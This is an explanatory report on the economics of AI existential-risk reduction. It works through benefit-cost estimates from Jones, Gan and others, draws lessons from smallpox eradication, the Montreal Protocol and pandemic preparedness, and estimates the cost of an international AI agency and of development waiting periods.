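In the last column, the best budget is above zero only in the case with a future generation, where it drops from 29.5% to about 5% of GDP. In the other cases, including the baseline, it falls to zero. The rough estimate of 1.8% has the same problem, and it comes to 0.18% a year when spread over a decade.

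Jones's percentages still apply to larger risks. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk over the decade, and 8.3% for a 5% risk. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the first dollar is worth spending once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and the best level of spending is 1% of GDP a year when the risk is about 2.6%.

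The recommendation of 1% therefore depends on which risk estimate one believes. Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in a century is roughly 1% a decade, which is too low to support it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Those figures would be high enough if they applied to a single decade, but the researchers weren't asked about the next ten years alone.

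These figures come from the March 2025 working paper. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still says that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he was unsure of the exact number but sure that it is far above current spending.

### How much risk does a dollar remove?

The corrected ratios depend just as heavily on how effective the spending is, and there is no evidence for any particular value. Jones's baseline is a guess about what would happen if a country spent its whole income for a year on AI safety, far more than any government would consider. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed the paper at a 2025 conference, marked the elasticity of 0.01 with two question marks in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*.

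In an economy of about $30 trillion, $10 billion is a three-thousandth of a year's GDP. On Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 850,000. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI needs to cut the risk by 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself, about thirteen times as much. Depending on the projects, the first $10 billion of research may well do that much better than Jones's curve, because researchers can start with the most promising projects and a curve fitted to a whole year's GDP doesn't account for that.

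Two papers from late 2026 start from this gap. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, and asks what a regulator could promise without knowing this. Gan models spending in terms of computing power, the resource that AI companies ration, instead of national income. In the model, a company divides its computing power among paying customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Safety knowledge accumulates, and each time it grows by a fixed amount, the monthly chance of losing control of the AI halves.

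Gan takes the scenario's numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's limit allows, so the danger would have to be halved 5.8 times. With all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work needs about 17 months. The company has 30 months before a rival overtakes it. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline.

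*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much customers would have to give up to reduce the risk. In the same scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed. It falls to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the most dangerous period of development, provided that the company does most of the safety work early. In a milder case, the same sacrifice lowers the chance from 25% to 14%. All investment in AI was about 1% of American GDP when Lashkari discussed Jones's paper. Unless AI services become a large part of the economy, Gan's customers are giving up a small fraction of 1% of GDP to remove about a third of the risk in the first case and over two-fifths in the second. On Jones's baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk. The two economists' estimates of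 what safety spending achieves differ by a factor of at least several hundred. If safety spending were anything like as productive as Gan estimates, the benefit-cost ratio of the first dollar would be far above 1, even at a risk of 1%. But Gan fitted that productivity to forecasters' opinions, and it has no more data behind it than Jones's.

### The Covid comparison

Jones introduces the model with the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least that large, a similar effort might be reasonable.

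Jones doesn't put much weight on this, because the pandemic was short and few people would say that the 4% of GDP Americans gave up was the right amount. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used the value of a statistical life and an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, and found that society would have paid 28% of GDP, seven times as much, to avoid the pandemic's deaths.

Taken at face value, the Covid figures support a smaller budget than Jones's model does. Giving up 4% of GDP to address a 0.3% risk of death implies giving up about 13% of one year's GDP to address a 1% risk. Over ten years that comes to 1.3% a year, which is justified only if the money removes the whole risk. At $85,000 of GDP per person, Americans gave up $3,400 each. If that had prevented as many deaths as the pandemic caused, it would have cost about $1.1 million per death avoided, a ninth of the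 official value of a life.

The comparison has another weakness, which Judith Chevalier points out in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a published comment on the paper. She explains that people who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves first, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Nobody can keep the benefit of preventing extinction to themselves.

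Chevalier's test case is asteroid defence, which is closer to AI in this respect. On a generous estimate, the US spent $3 billion on it over about a decade. Chevalier guesses that this halved a risk of about 2.4 in a million a year. Over ten years that is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000, or about 4,000 expected American deaths avoided, at roughly $0.75 million each. If the spending reflects what Americans want, they value avoiding extinction at about a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones assumes. It may instead reflect how badly voters judge very small probabilities, or each country's hope that another will pay. Chevalier doesn't choose among these explanations, and agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly more in reducing AI risk.

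### Growth against risk

Jones's 2025 model takes the arrival of AI as given. His earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asks when a society should stop using a technology that makes it richer but might destroy it. In the simplest version of that paper's model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity.

If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling is worth the same, another year of AI adds 0.1 to the value of being alive, measured in years of consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing that value, so the gain exceeds the expected loss until the value reaches 10. On Lashkari's reading of the evidence, the value starts at about 6 and rises by 0.1 a year, so society should keep using AI for 40 years. By then, according to a summary of Jones's talk at Markus Academy (2023), an online economics seminar, consumption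 has grown 55-fold and there is a one in three chance that humanity has died out. The result surprised even Jones, according to an article from SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute.

The answer changes a lot if people tire of extra consumption more quickly. Jones (2025), in slides from November, puts the acceptable risk at 2% or less for such people, because they value extra years of life more than extra consumption. But if AI also halved death rates by curing disease, even they should accept a risk of about 25%, since a selfish person doesn't care whether cancer or AI kills them.

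In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find a far lower tolerance for risk. They model a planner who acts for all humanity and must decide whether to let AI take over the economy. In their preferred case, AI would bring growth of 30% a year, but the planner still refuses if the chance of immediate extinction is above 0.28%.

That limit follows almost entirely from how they measure satisfaction. In the preferred case satisfaction has a maximum, and their results imply that people today are already at about 99.5% of it. Unlimited wealth could add only half a per cent to the value of life, so the planner won't accept a risk of more than a fraction of a per cent to get it. The same assumption makes a year of life worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, compared with about four and a half times under Jones's $10 million figure. Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% is therefore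 hard to reconcile with the values of life that governments use.

Their estimates of willingness to pay avoid most of this problem because they use the logarithmic case, where a year of life is worth about eleven times a year's consumption. They assume that AI takes over, which brings a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. To eliminate both risks, the planner would give up about 25% of consumption every year, forever, if growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%. The lowest figure across all the growth and discount rates they tried is 12%, so they put willingness to pay at 10% or more. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, willingness to pay is 87.5%.

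Growiec and Prettner describe the two 1% risks as consistent with the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the danger below 0.01%. But those risks apply only after an AI takeover, which is very unlikely in their own scenario for LeCun, and together they are about 200 times his overall figure. For a total risk of 0.01%, the same formula gives roughly 0.2% of consumption a year. All of these figures, including the 25%, are what the planner would pay to eliminate the risk completely. The calculation does not include how much a real programme would cost or how much risk it would remove, so the figures cover only the benefit side of a benefit-cost ratio.

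### Does a greater danger make people less willing to pay?

In Jones's model, a higher risk justifies more spending, at least within the range of the main cases. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds an opposing effect, in which a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more and so weakens the case for spending. People discount the future partly because they may not live to see it. Those who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own death by having children, but not for the extinction of everyone. If population is constant and nothing else makes people impatient, their discount rate equals the yearly risk of extinction.

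When people believe this risk is higher, they give the future less weight. If the perceived risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, a benefit due in 50 years falls from 95% of its full weight to 61%. Anything that takes a long time to bring benefits becomes less attractive, including slow investments in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why governments do so little about climate change and pandemics. Their result is theoretical, and they don't test it against how people behave.

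They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk of extinction. People who believe this also expect to live longer and so discount the future less. The measure then looks better to them both because it lowers the risk and because they discount its benefits less. This exception covers most of the spending in Jones's model, which is meant to reduce a danger due within ten years. The paradox matters more for projects whose protection starts decades from now, and for any project that people doubt will work.

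### Who spends, and on what

In Jones's model, one typical person makes every decision, so the model doesn't address who pays. Jones doesn't specify whether the year's GDP in the baseline is America's or the world's. If removing half of the removable risk takes a year of the world's GDP, and the United States pays alone, its spending reduces risk only about a quarter as much as it would if the baseline meant American GDP, and the first-dollar ratio also falls to about a quarter.

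It is also unclear what the money would buy. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk also change how companies build AI. Fifteen per cent of GDP was then about fifteen times all American investment in AI, and it is difficult to imagine enough useful safety projects to spend that much on. If the main way to reduce the risk is to slow development, the cost is lost growth, and the question becomes the trade-off between growth and risk in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

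Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax the specialised chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue on safety research. Gan turns this into a choice between taking computing power from customers and taking it from research on more capable models. Which is better depends on what happens once the most dangerous period ends. If companies can then give their customers the computing power they used for research, customers lose a lot from a delay, and it is better to take computing power from customers now. In Gan's main scenario, this is the better choice if customers end up with more than about 64% of all computing power. Otherwise, some should come from research too.

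*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. The paper instead analyses what incentives such a system would have to help or harm them. If the system often had reason to help, the probability in Jones's formula should be lower, and the best budget would be smaller.

Competition makes even a well-justified budget hard to spend. Jones told Stanford GSB that the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all of them slowed down but none wants to do so alone. Chevalier expects something similar between countries. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and most other countries spend almost nothing, even though asteroids, unlike AI, offer no one a profit. If the United States limited its own companies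 to reduce risk, countries that stand to gain more from rapid growth might speed up, which would undo part of the reduction.

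## What have past prevention programmes and treaties returned?

Estimates of what AI safety spending achieves differ several hundredfold because nobody has results to check them against. Economists have estimated the returns on older government prevention efforts that do have results, such as eradicating smallpox, phasing out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and protecting towns from floods and earthquakes over decades. The best-known figure is a benefit-cost ratio of about 450 for smallpox.

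### Smallpox

In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign to eradicate smallpox. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease, but it still killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year elsewhere, so they kept vaccinating against imported cases. Health workers isolated the last natural case in October 1977.

In *Eradication versus control*, the economist Scott Barrett calculates a benefit-cost ratio of 450 for eradicating smallpox. Eradication permanently saves the world about $1.35 billion a year, which is worth $45 billion at a discount rate of 3% ($1.35 billion ÷ 0.03). Barrett divides this by the roughly $100 million that international funders spent over ten years, which he treats as the extra cost of eradicating the disease instead of merely controlling it.

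The inputs come from a 1988 history of the smallpox campaign by Frank Fenner and colleagues. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, gives Fenner's totals as a benefit of $1.42 billion a year, $98 million in international spending, and about $200 million in spending by the countries where smallpox was still spreading. The ratio is 483 if only the international spending is counted and 159 if all the spending is. Donald Henderson, who directed the campaign, gave a reason to prefer the higher ratio when he wrote that most of the affected countries spent little more than they were already spending on control. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on what malaria programmes can learn from smallpox, quotes the passage.

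The benefits are less certain than the costs. Fenner's team estimated them for India and the United States and scaled them up to all poor and all rich countries. They put India's gain at $722 million a year, but an earlier estimate in 1985 was $150 million. Scaling up from the lower figure would cut the world's gain to about $570 million a year and the benefit-cost ratio on all spending from 159 to 64. The calculation also assumes that smallpox would have gone on killing at the same rate forever, although some 30 countries had stopped its spread in the seven years before 1967 with little outside help.

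A larger error in the opposite direction is that these figures put almost no value on the lives saved. The total benefit to poor countries, $1.07 billion a year, is about $700 or less for each person smallpox was killing there. Valuing each life at even $50,000, the figure Posner used for remote dangers, would make preventing 1.5 million deaths a year worth $75 billion. The smallpox ratio therefore mostly reflects vaccination costs and lost work, and it isn't comparable with ratios for AI or nuclear war that value each life at $7 million or more.

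The benefits of smallpox eradication exceed its costs even under harsh assumptions. If the benefits start ten years after the spending and the discount rate is 7%, Fenner's benefit-cost ratio of 159 falls to about 35.

Smallpox eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, mostly on vaccination, which is worth $5 billion at a 3% discount rate. Had the country paid the entire international bill, its benefit-cost ratio would still have been 50. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calculates that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days. Yet the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, only narrowly approved the campaign, and funding ran short until Sweden and others provided more. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) concludes that success was not inevitable, although in theory no country had a reason to hold back.

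### The campaigns that did not finish

Miller and colleagues describe five attempts to eradicate a disease worldwide, of which only the smallpox campaign had succeeded when they wrote. The Rockefeller Foundation set out to eradicate yellow fever in 1915, but by 1932 it was clear that the disease persisted in animals and kept returning from them. WHO began a global campaign against malaria in 1955, mainly by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. It cost more than $2 billion and failed.

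The malaria campaign's funding was about seven times the total cost of smallpox eradication. A funder who had paid for both would have a combined benefit-cost ratio of about 20, compared with 159 for smallpox alone, before any adjustment for inflation. The combined ratio is too low because it counts the malaria campaign's benefit as zero, and the spraying must have prevented some illness while it lasted.

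The polio campaign began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000. By the end of 2019, outside donors had contributed more than $17.3 billion. An earlier analysis, which assumed eradication by 2012, had estimated the net benefit at $48 billion to $59 billion in 2019 dollars. Thompson and Kalkowska, in *An Updated Economic Analysis of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, lowered the estimate to $28 billion because the campaign had taken longer and countries had added a more expensive vaccine. They still expected the campaign to prevent about 3 million cases of paralysis between 1988 and 2029. Their figure assumes eradication in 2023, but wild polio persisted past that date too.

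Eradicating polio is difficult partly because a lapse in one place can undo progress elsewhere. In 2004 local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano claimed the vaccine was contaminated and refused to take part in a national immunisation day. Polio then spread to nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run special vaccination programmes across an area with more than 300 million people.

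Barrett uses game theory to work out when countries will finish eradicating a disease. If every country gains by eliminating the disease at home whatever other countries do, no treaty is needed. Some diseases are worth eliminating only once every other country has done so, and then each government needs a credible assurance that the others will. The hardest case is a disease that the last country has no reason to eliminate, even though the world as a whole would gain. Somebody then has to pay that country or compel it, and WHO can't compel countries. An eradication programme can therefore fail even if its benefit-cost ratio is far above 1.

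### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty to protect the ozone layer avoided the hardest case, at least for the United States. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

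A benefit-cost analysis helped to decide the American position on the Montreal Protocol. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) describes a split within the Reagan administration, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in favour of strict controls and the budget office sceptical. The President's Council of Economic Advisers broke the deadlock before the signing when it reported that the value of preventing skin-cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the industry's cost estimate or the EPA's.

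EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) gives the detailed figures. It came out eleven months after the treaty was signed and five months before it took effect. EPA expected that without controls the ozone layer would thin by half by 2100, causing about 3.7 million extra skin-cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075. It valued each death at $3 million and discounted at 2%. The last two columns below are calculated from EPA's totals, in billions of 1985 dollars.

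| Option | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Average ratio | Ratio of the added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze CFCs | 3,314 | 7 | 473 | 473 |
| Cut CFCs by 20% | 3,396 | 12 | 283 | 16 |
| Cut CFCs by 50% | 3,488 | 13 | 268 | 92 |
| Cut CFCs by 50% and freeze halons (the treaty) | 3,575 | 21 | 170 | 11 |
| The treaty, plus an 80% CFC cut in the US | 3,589 | 24 | 150 | 5 |

The treaty's average ratio is 170, but most of the gain comes from the freeze, which stops CFC use from growing. Further steps have marginal ratios between about 5 and 92, and the 92 is unreliable because it depends on a cost difference that EPA rounded to $1 billion. A government that used the average to justify one further step would therefore overstate the return by a factor of ten or more.

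The discount rate matters here as much as it does for AI, because most of the deaths would come late in this century or after it. At a 6% rate, counting only cancer deaths, EPA's ratio falls to about 12.

EPA also listed several effects it couldn't price, including the warming caused by CFCs, which turned out to be large. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a briefing from an institute that campaigns for fast climate action, credits the treaty and its later amendments with avoiding 2.5°C of warming. Even if the true figure is half that, EPA left out one of the largest benefits. According to Sunstein, the costs were also lower than forecast because companies found substitutes.

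The worldwide ratio is much lower. The Government of Canada (1997) estimated global costs of $235 billion between 1987 and 2060, and benefits to fisheries, farming and materials of $459 billion, a ratio of about 2. It listed health effects separately, including 333,500 skin-cancer deaths avoided, but did not assign them a dollar value. Sunstein adds $333 billion for those deaths, or $1 million each, and $339 billion for cataracts and non-fatal cancers, which raises the ratio to 4.8.

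The ratios of 4.8 and 170 differ mostly because the estimates cover different periods and place different values on a death. EPA expected ozone loss without controls to be about 16% in 2050 and 50% in 2100, so a study that stops in 2060 misses the worst of the damage. EPA also valued a death at three times Sunstein's figure.

All of these ratios compare the treaty with a world in which CFC use keeps growing. Many countries cut their emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required, which led some economists to argue that it only formalised cuts governments would have made anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates how CFC production rose with income between 1976 and 1988, then projects that relationship forward to represent a world without the treaty. If the sceptics were right, the gain from cutting CFCs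 would be just as large, but less of it would be due to the treaty.

### Why it was easy to sign

EPA calculated that if no other country had joined the Montreal Protocol, the United States would have spent the same $21 billion and gained $1,373 billion, a ratio of 65. American cuts alone would have delayed the ozone loss, reducing it in 2050 from 15.7% to 10.4%, but by 2100 it would have been 49% instead of 50%.

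With other countries in the Montreal Protocol, ozone loss in 2100 would be only 1.2%. The American gain would rise to $3.575 trillion, about $2.2 trillion more than from acting alone, while the American cost would stay at $21 billion. The United States therefore had good reason to cut CFCs whether or not others did, and to persuade them to join. Sunstein concludes that it had no incentive to defect.

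The cost to the United States was small in part because it had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and was partly asking other countries to catch up. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes and wanted a worldwide market for them. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action.

Other governments saw less to gain. The European Community, which had Britain's chemical industry to protect, proposed only a freeze, while the Americans proposed a 95% cut, and the treaty settled on 50%. Even this unusually easy agreement needed payments and penalties to get every country to join. Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts and a fund that started at $400 million, and the treaty allowed trade sanctions against countries that didn't comply.

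Sunstein contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. He argues that Kyoto would not have been worth its cost to the United States even if every other party had complied. The United States never ratified it. Daniel Magraw, in a response summarised with the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objects that the comparison plays down how different the two problems are, and doubts that benefit-cost analysis is reliable enough to support the argument.

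Few measures pay for a country that acts alone. One that receives 4% of the benefit needs a worldwide ratio above 25.

Some AI measures may pass that test, since Shulman and Thornley's package, which includes safety research, passes it for the United States. Limits on AI development are different, because a country that holds back its own companies while rivals carry on bears the cost and removes little of the danger. The United States would have been in the same position by 2100 if it had cut CFCs alone. A country would gain from limits on AI only if others accepted them too, and some of them would want compensation.

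The smallpox eradication campaign ran short of money, even though the United States would have had a benefit-cost ratio of 50 from funding all of it, compared with 65 for cutting CFCs on its own. This suggests that countries cannot be relied on to fund prevention even when it is in their own interest.

### Floods, earthquakes and pandemics

More ordinary prevention has had lower benefit-cost ratios. Reinhard Mechler's 2016 review covered decades of benefit-cost studies of measures against natural disasters, and *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives his median ratio as about 4. That median combines flood walls, building codes and warning systems, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. It is still a more useful starting point than 450 for a new programme meant to prevent a disaster when nothing else is known about it.

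The World Bank estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses these estimates. Based on Shulman and Thornley's figures, cutting the chance of another Covid by a fifth is worth about $32 billion a year to Americans. If the United States paid the World Bank's entire bill, the benefit-cost ratio would therefore be between 9 and 17, which passes the test for acting alone. The ratio depends on the 20% figure, though, which is a judgement about what better clinics and laboratories would achieve.

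A newer estimate covers only benefits. Graham and colleagues (2025), whom the Taiwanese researchers cite, estimate Australia's loss from pandemic risk at about $4.45 billion and its loss from the risk of nuclear war at $3.58 billion. Australia could gain at most these amounts by eliminating each risk, and calculating a benefit-cost ratio would also require the cost of reducing it.

### Pathogens that could end humanity

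Millett and Snyder-Beattie asked whether the same spending on health systems, which they put at about $250 billion per century, would be worthwhile as protection against human extinction. They kept the 20% reduction for ordinary biological attacks but assumed only a 1% reduction in extinction risk, since anyone who built a pathogen to kill everybody would design it to defeat medical defences.

Nobody has data on extinctions, so they estimated the risk in three ways:

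- A survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance that an engineered one would.
- A risk assessment of experiments on dangerous viruses. It put the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident starts a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse.
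- A pattern in past attacks. In chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer. Extending that line to 5 billion deaths gives a chance of about 1 in 70,000 per attack. With one attack a year, and one in ten of those extreme cases ending in extinction, the risk is 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.5 in a million.

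They multiplied each risk by the 1% reduction and by about 10 million billion future years of life, close to what Matheny used for asteroids. In a second version, they discounted the future. The final column here converts their discounted costs into benefit-cost ratios by valuing a year of life at $100,000.

| Source of the risk estimate | Risk per century | Cost per year of life, undiscounted | Cost at a 5% discount rate | Ratio at a 5% discount rate |
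|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 | 2 to 77 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million | 0.006 to 0.3 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

Without discounting, the spending appears to return far more than it costs under all three estimates. With discounting, it repays its cost only under the survey's estimate, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call highly subjective and probably unreliable. The other two estimates use factors they chose without data, such as the 1 in 10,000, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Those two may also be too low, because they are based on a period when few people could build a dangerous virus.

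The paper finds that guarding against extinction is at least 100 times cheaper than guarding against attacks that kill up to 100,000 people. It leaves natural pandemics out of that comparison, although the same health systems would help against them. If a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu, which killed 50 million people, happens once a century, the $250 billion would save 500 million years of life at $500 each, before discounting. This uses the paper's own assumptions of a 20% reduction and 50 years of life per death. On those numbers, protection against ordinary pandemics is enough to justify the spending, and any reduction in the risk of extinction is an additional benefit.

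### How far these cases carry over

Smallpox eradication and the Montreal Protocol are famous because they worked, so averaging such cases will overstate what to expect from the next one. Fenner and Barrett also calculated their returns after smallpox had been eradicated, so they did not have to allow for failure. An analyst in 1967 would have had to multiply the benefits by the probability of success, and the campaign's leaders later wrote that the gap between success and failure was narrow. If the chance had been one in five, the success rate of the five global campaigns, the ratio of 159 would have been about 32. That chance is probably too pessimistic for smallpox, because the vaccine survived heat and worked in one dose, every patient had a recognisable rash, and the disease spread slowly enough for health workers to vaccinate the people around each case.

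With a benefit-cost ratio of 159, the campaign would have been worth trying even if its chance of success had been only 1 in 159. A programme that returns 4 times its cost if it works needs at least a 1 in 4 chance of success. Most proposals have ratios closer to 4, so an honest estimate of the odds of failure matters much more for them.

Hindsight doesn't bias the Montreal estimates, because EPA made them before the treaty took effect. They are also the closest of these cases to a calculation about AI, because almost all the deaths were decades away and projected by a model. But chemists knew how CFCs destroyed ozone, doctors had linked ozone loss to skin cancer, and by 1985 scientists had found that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Governments could then count the tonnes of CFCs that factories made and watch the ozone layer respond, just as WHO could count smallpox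 cases until there were none. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for the risk of an AI disaster, so an agency set up to reduce it would struggle to show whether it was succeeding.

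## What would an international AI agency or treaty cost, and how much risk could it remove?

Nobody appears to have published a benefit-cost ratio for a whole AI treaty or agency, and even the costs are hard to find. In the forum post *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked how much growth the world would lose by slowing AI down, and had not seen a great analysis of it. But others have published some of the figures needed, and these are enough to calculate a rough ratio if we add a few invented inputs.

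### What the money would buy

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes several bodies that governments could create. A commission would establish the scientific consensus on AI's risks, an organisation would set safety standards and perhaps check that companies follow them, and a joint project would give safety researchers computing power and access to the strongest models. Another body would spread access to AI in poorer countries, which might give those countries a reason to accept the rules. The paper's summary gives no cost estimate for any of these bodies.

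*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more drastic. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models on the scale of some already in use. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

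| Proposal | Nearest existing model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Salaries |
| Standards and inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspectors, and some delay for companies |
| Joint safety research | CERN | Computing power and scientists |
| Verified limit on development | Arms control treaties | Monitoring, and the growth that the world gives up |

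Almost all proposals for an international AI agency or treaty have yet to be carried out. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an overview written before the United Nations' scientific panel on AI had started work, mentions dozens of recommended designs. It lists that panel and a UN dialogue on AI as the only ones that may have been put into practice, and it finds no initiative that deals with compliance.

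### Staff, research and monitoring

Shulman and Thornley proposed a larger budget of $80 million a year for the body overseeing the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a fair guide to the running costs of a treaty office that does little inspecting. They also proposed spending $10 billion on AI safety research and rule-making over ten years, or $1 billion a year.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and monitor each other. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, puts the cost of the initial monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. Monitoring would also add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. American investment in AI was about 1% of GDP in 2025, or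 roughly $300 billion, so even if all of it went on data centres, the added cost would be $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year.

Much of that hardware does not exist yet. The think tank IFP wants the US government and industry to build prototypes, test sites and one fully verifiable data centre. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies made a similar request in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*; text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted Washington to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown, so meeting their request would require some research spending now but would not reduce growth until somebody used the tools.

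### An illustration

The office, the research and the top of the monitoring range add up to a little over $4 billion a year. Suppose, then, that an agency costs $5 billion a year for ten years. Suppose also that the chance of an AI disaster that kills 5 billion people is 1% over the decade, and that the agency removes 1% of that risk, which is 0.01 percentage points. A life counts as $1.5 million, far below the American figure because most of the world is much poorer. These inputs are an illustration, and nobody has measured any of them. Without discounting:

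- 5 billion lives × $1.5 million is $7,500 trillion.
- $7,500 trillion × 0.01% is $750 billion.
- $750 billion ÷ $50 billion is a ratio of 15.

The agency would avoid 500,000 expected deaths at $100,000 each, and would break even if it removed only one part in 1,500 of the risk. It might not achieve even that. On Jones's baseline curve, if it refers to American GDP, $50 billion of safety spending would lower a 1% risk by about 1 in 170,000 in absolute terms, for a benefit-cost ratio of about 0.9. A treaty might do better than research because it can change what companies build, but doing so would bring in the largest cost.

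If the agency's rules also slowed AI enough to lower world output by 0.1% a year, the loss would be about $117 billion a year, or $1.17 trillion over the decade. The benefit-cost ratio would be $750 billion ÷ $1,220 billion, or about 0.6, and the agency's own budget would be only 4% of the total cost. The ratio falls below 1 once the loss passes $70 billion a year, about 0.06% of world output. Statisticians revise GDP estimates by more than that, so nobody could observe directly whether the loss had passed this threshold.

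The same calculation for the United States alone, valuing each life at $7 million, gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 2.6 if Americans pay the entire $50 billion. Adding a loss of 0.1% of American output to the cost lowers the ratio to about 0.4.

### What a delay does to growth

A loss of 0.1% could come from a 37-day delay. If AI adds one percentage point to world growth every year, and its entire contribution arrives 37 days late, output in each later year is about 0.1% lower than it would have been (1% × 37/365). A proposal from late 2026 involves a delay of that length.

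Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on how fast the frontier as a whole advances. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

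Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both waiting periods through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. The table extends their figures using the illustration's $7,500 trillion, ten years of lost output, and the assumption that all of AI's contribution to growth is delayed by the same amount.

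| Wait after each new model | Delay | Output lost each year, if AI adds 1 point to growth | Share of a 1% risk that the delay must remove to pay | Same, if AI adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | $119 billion | 1.6% | 16% |
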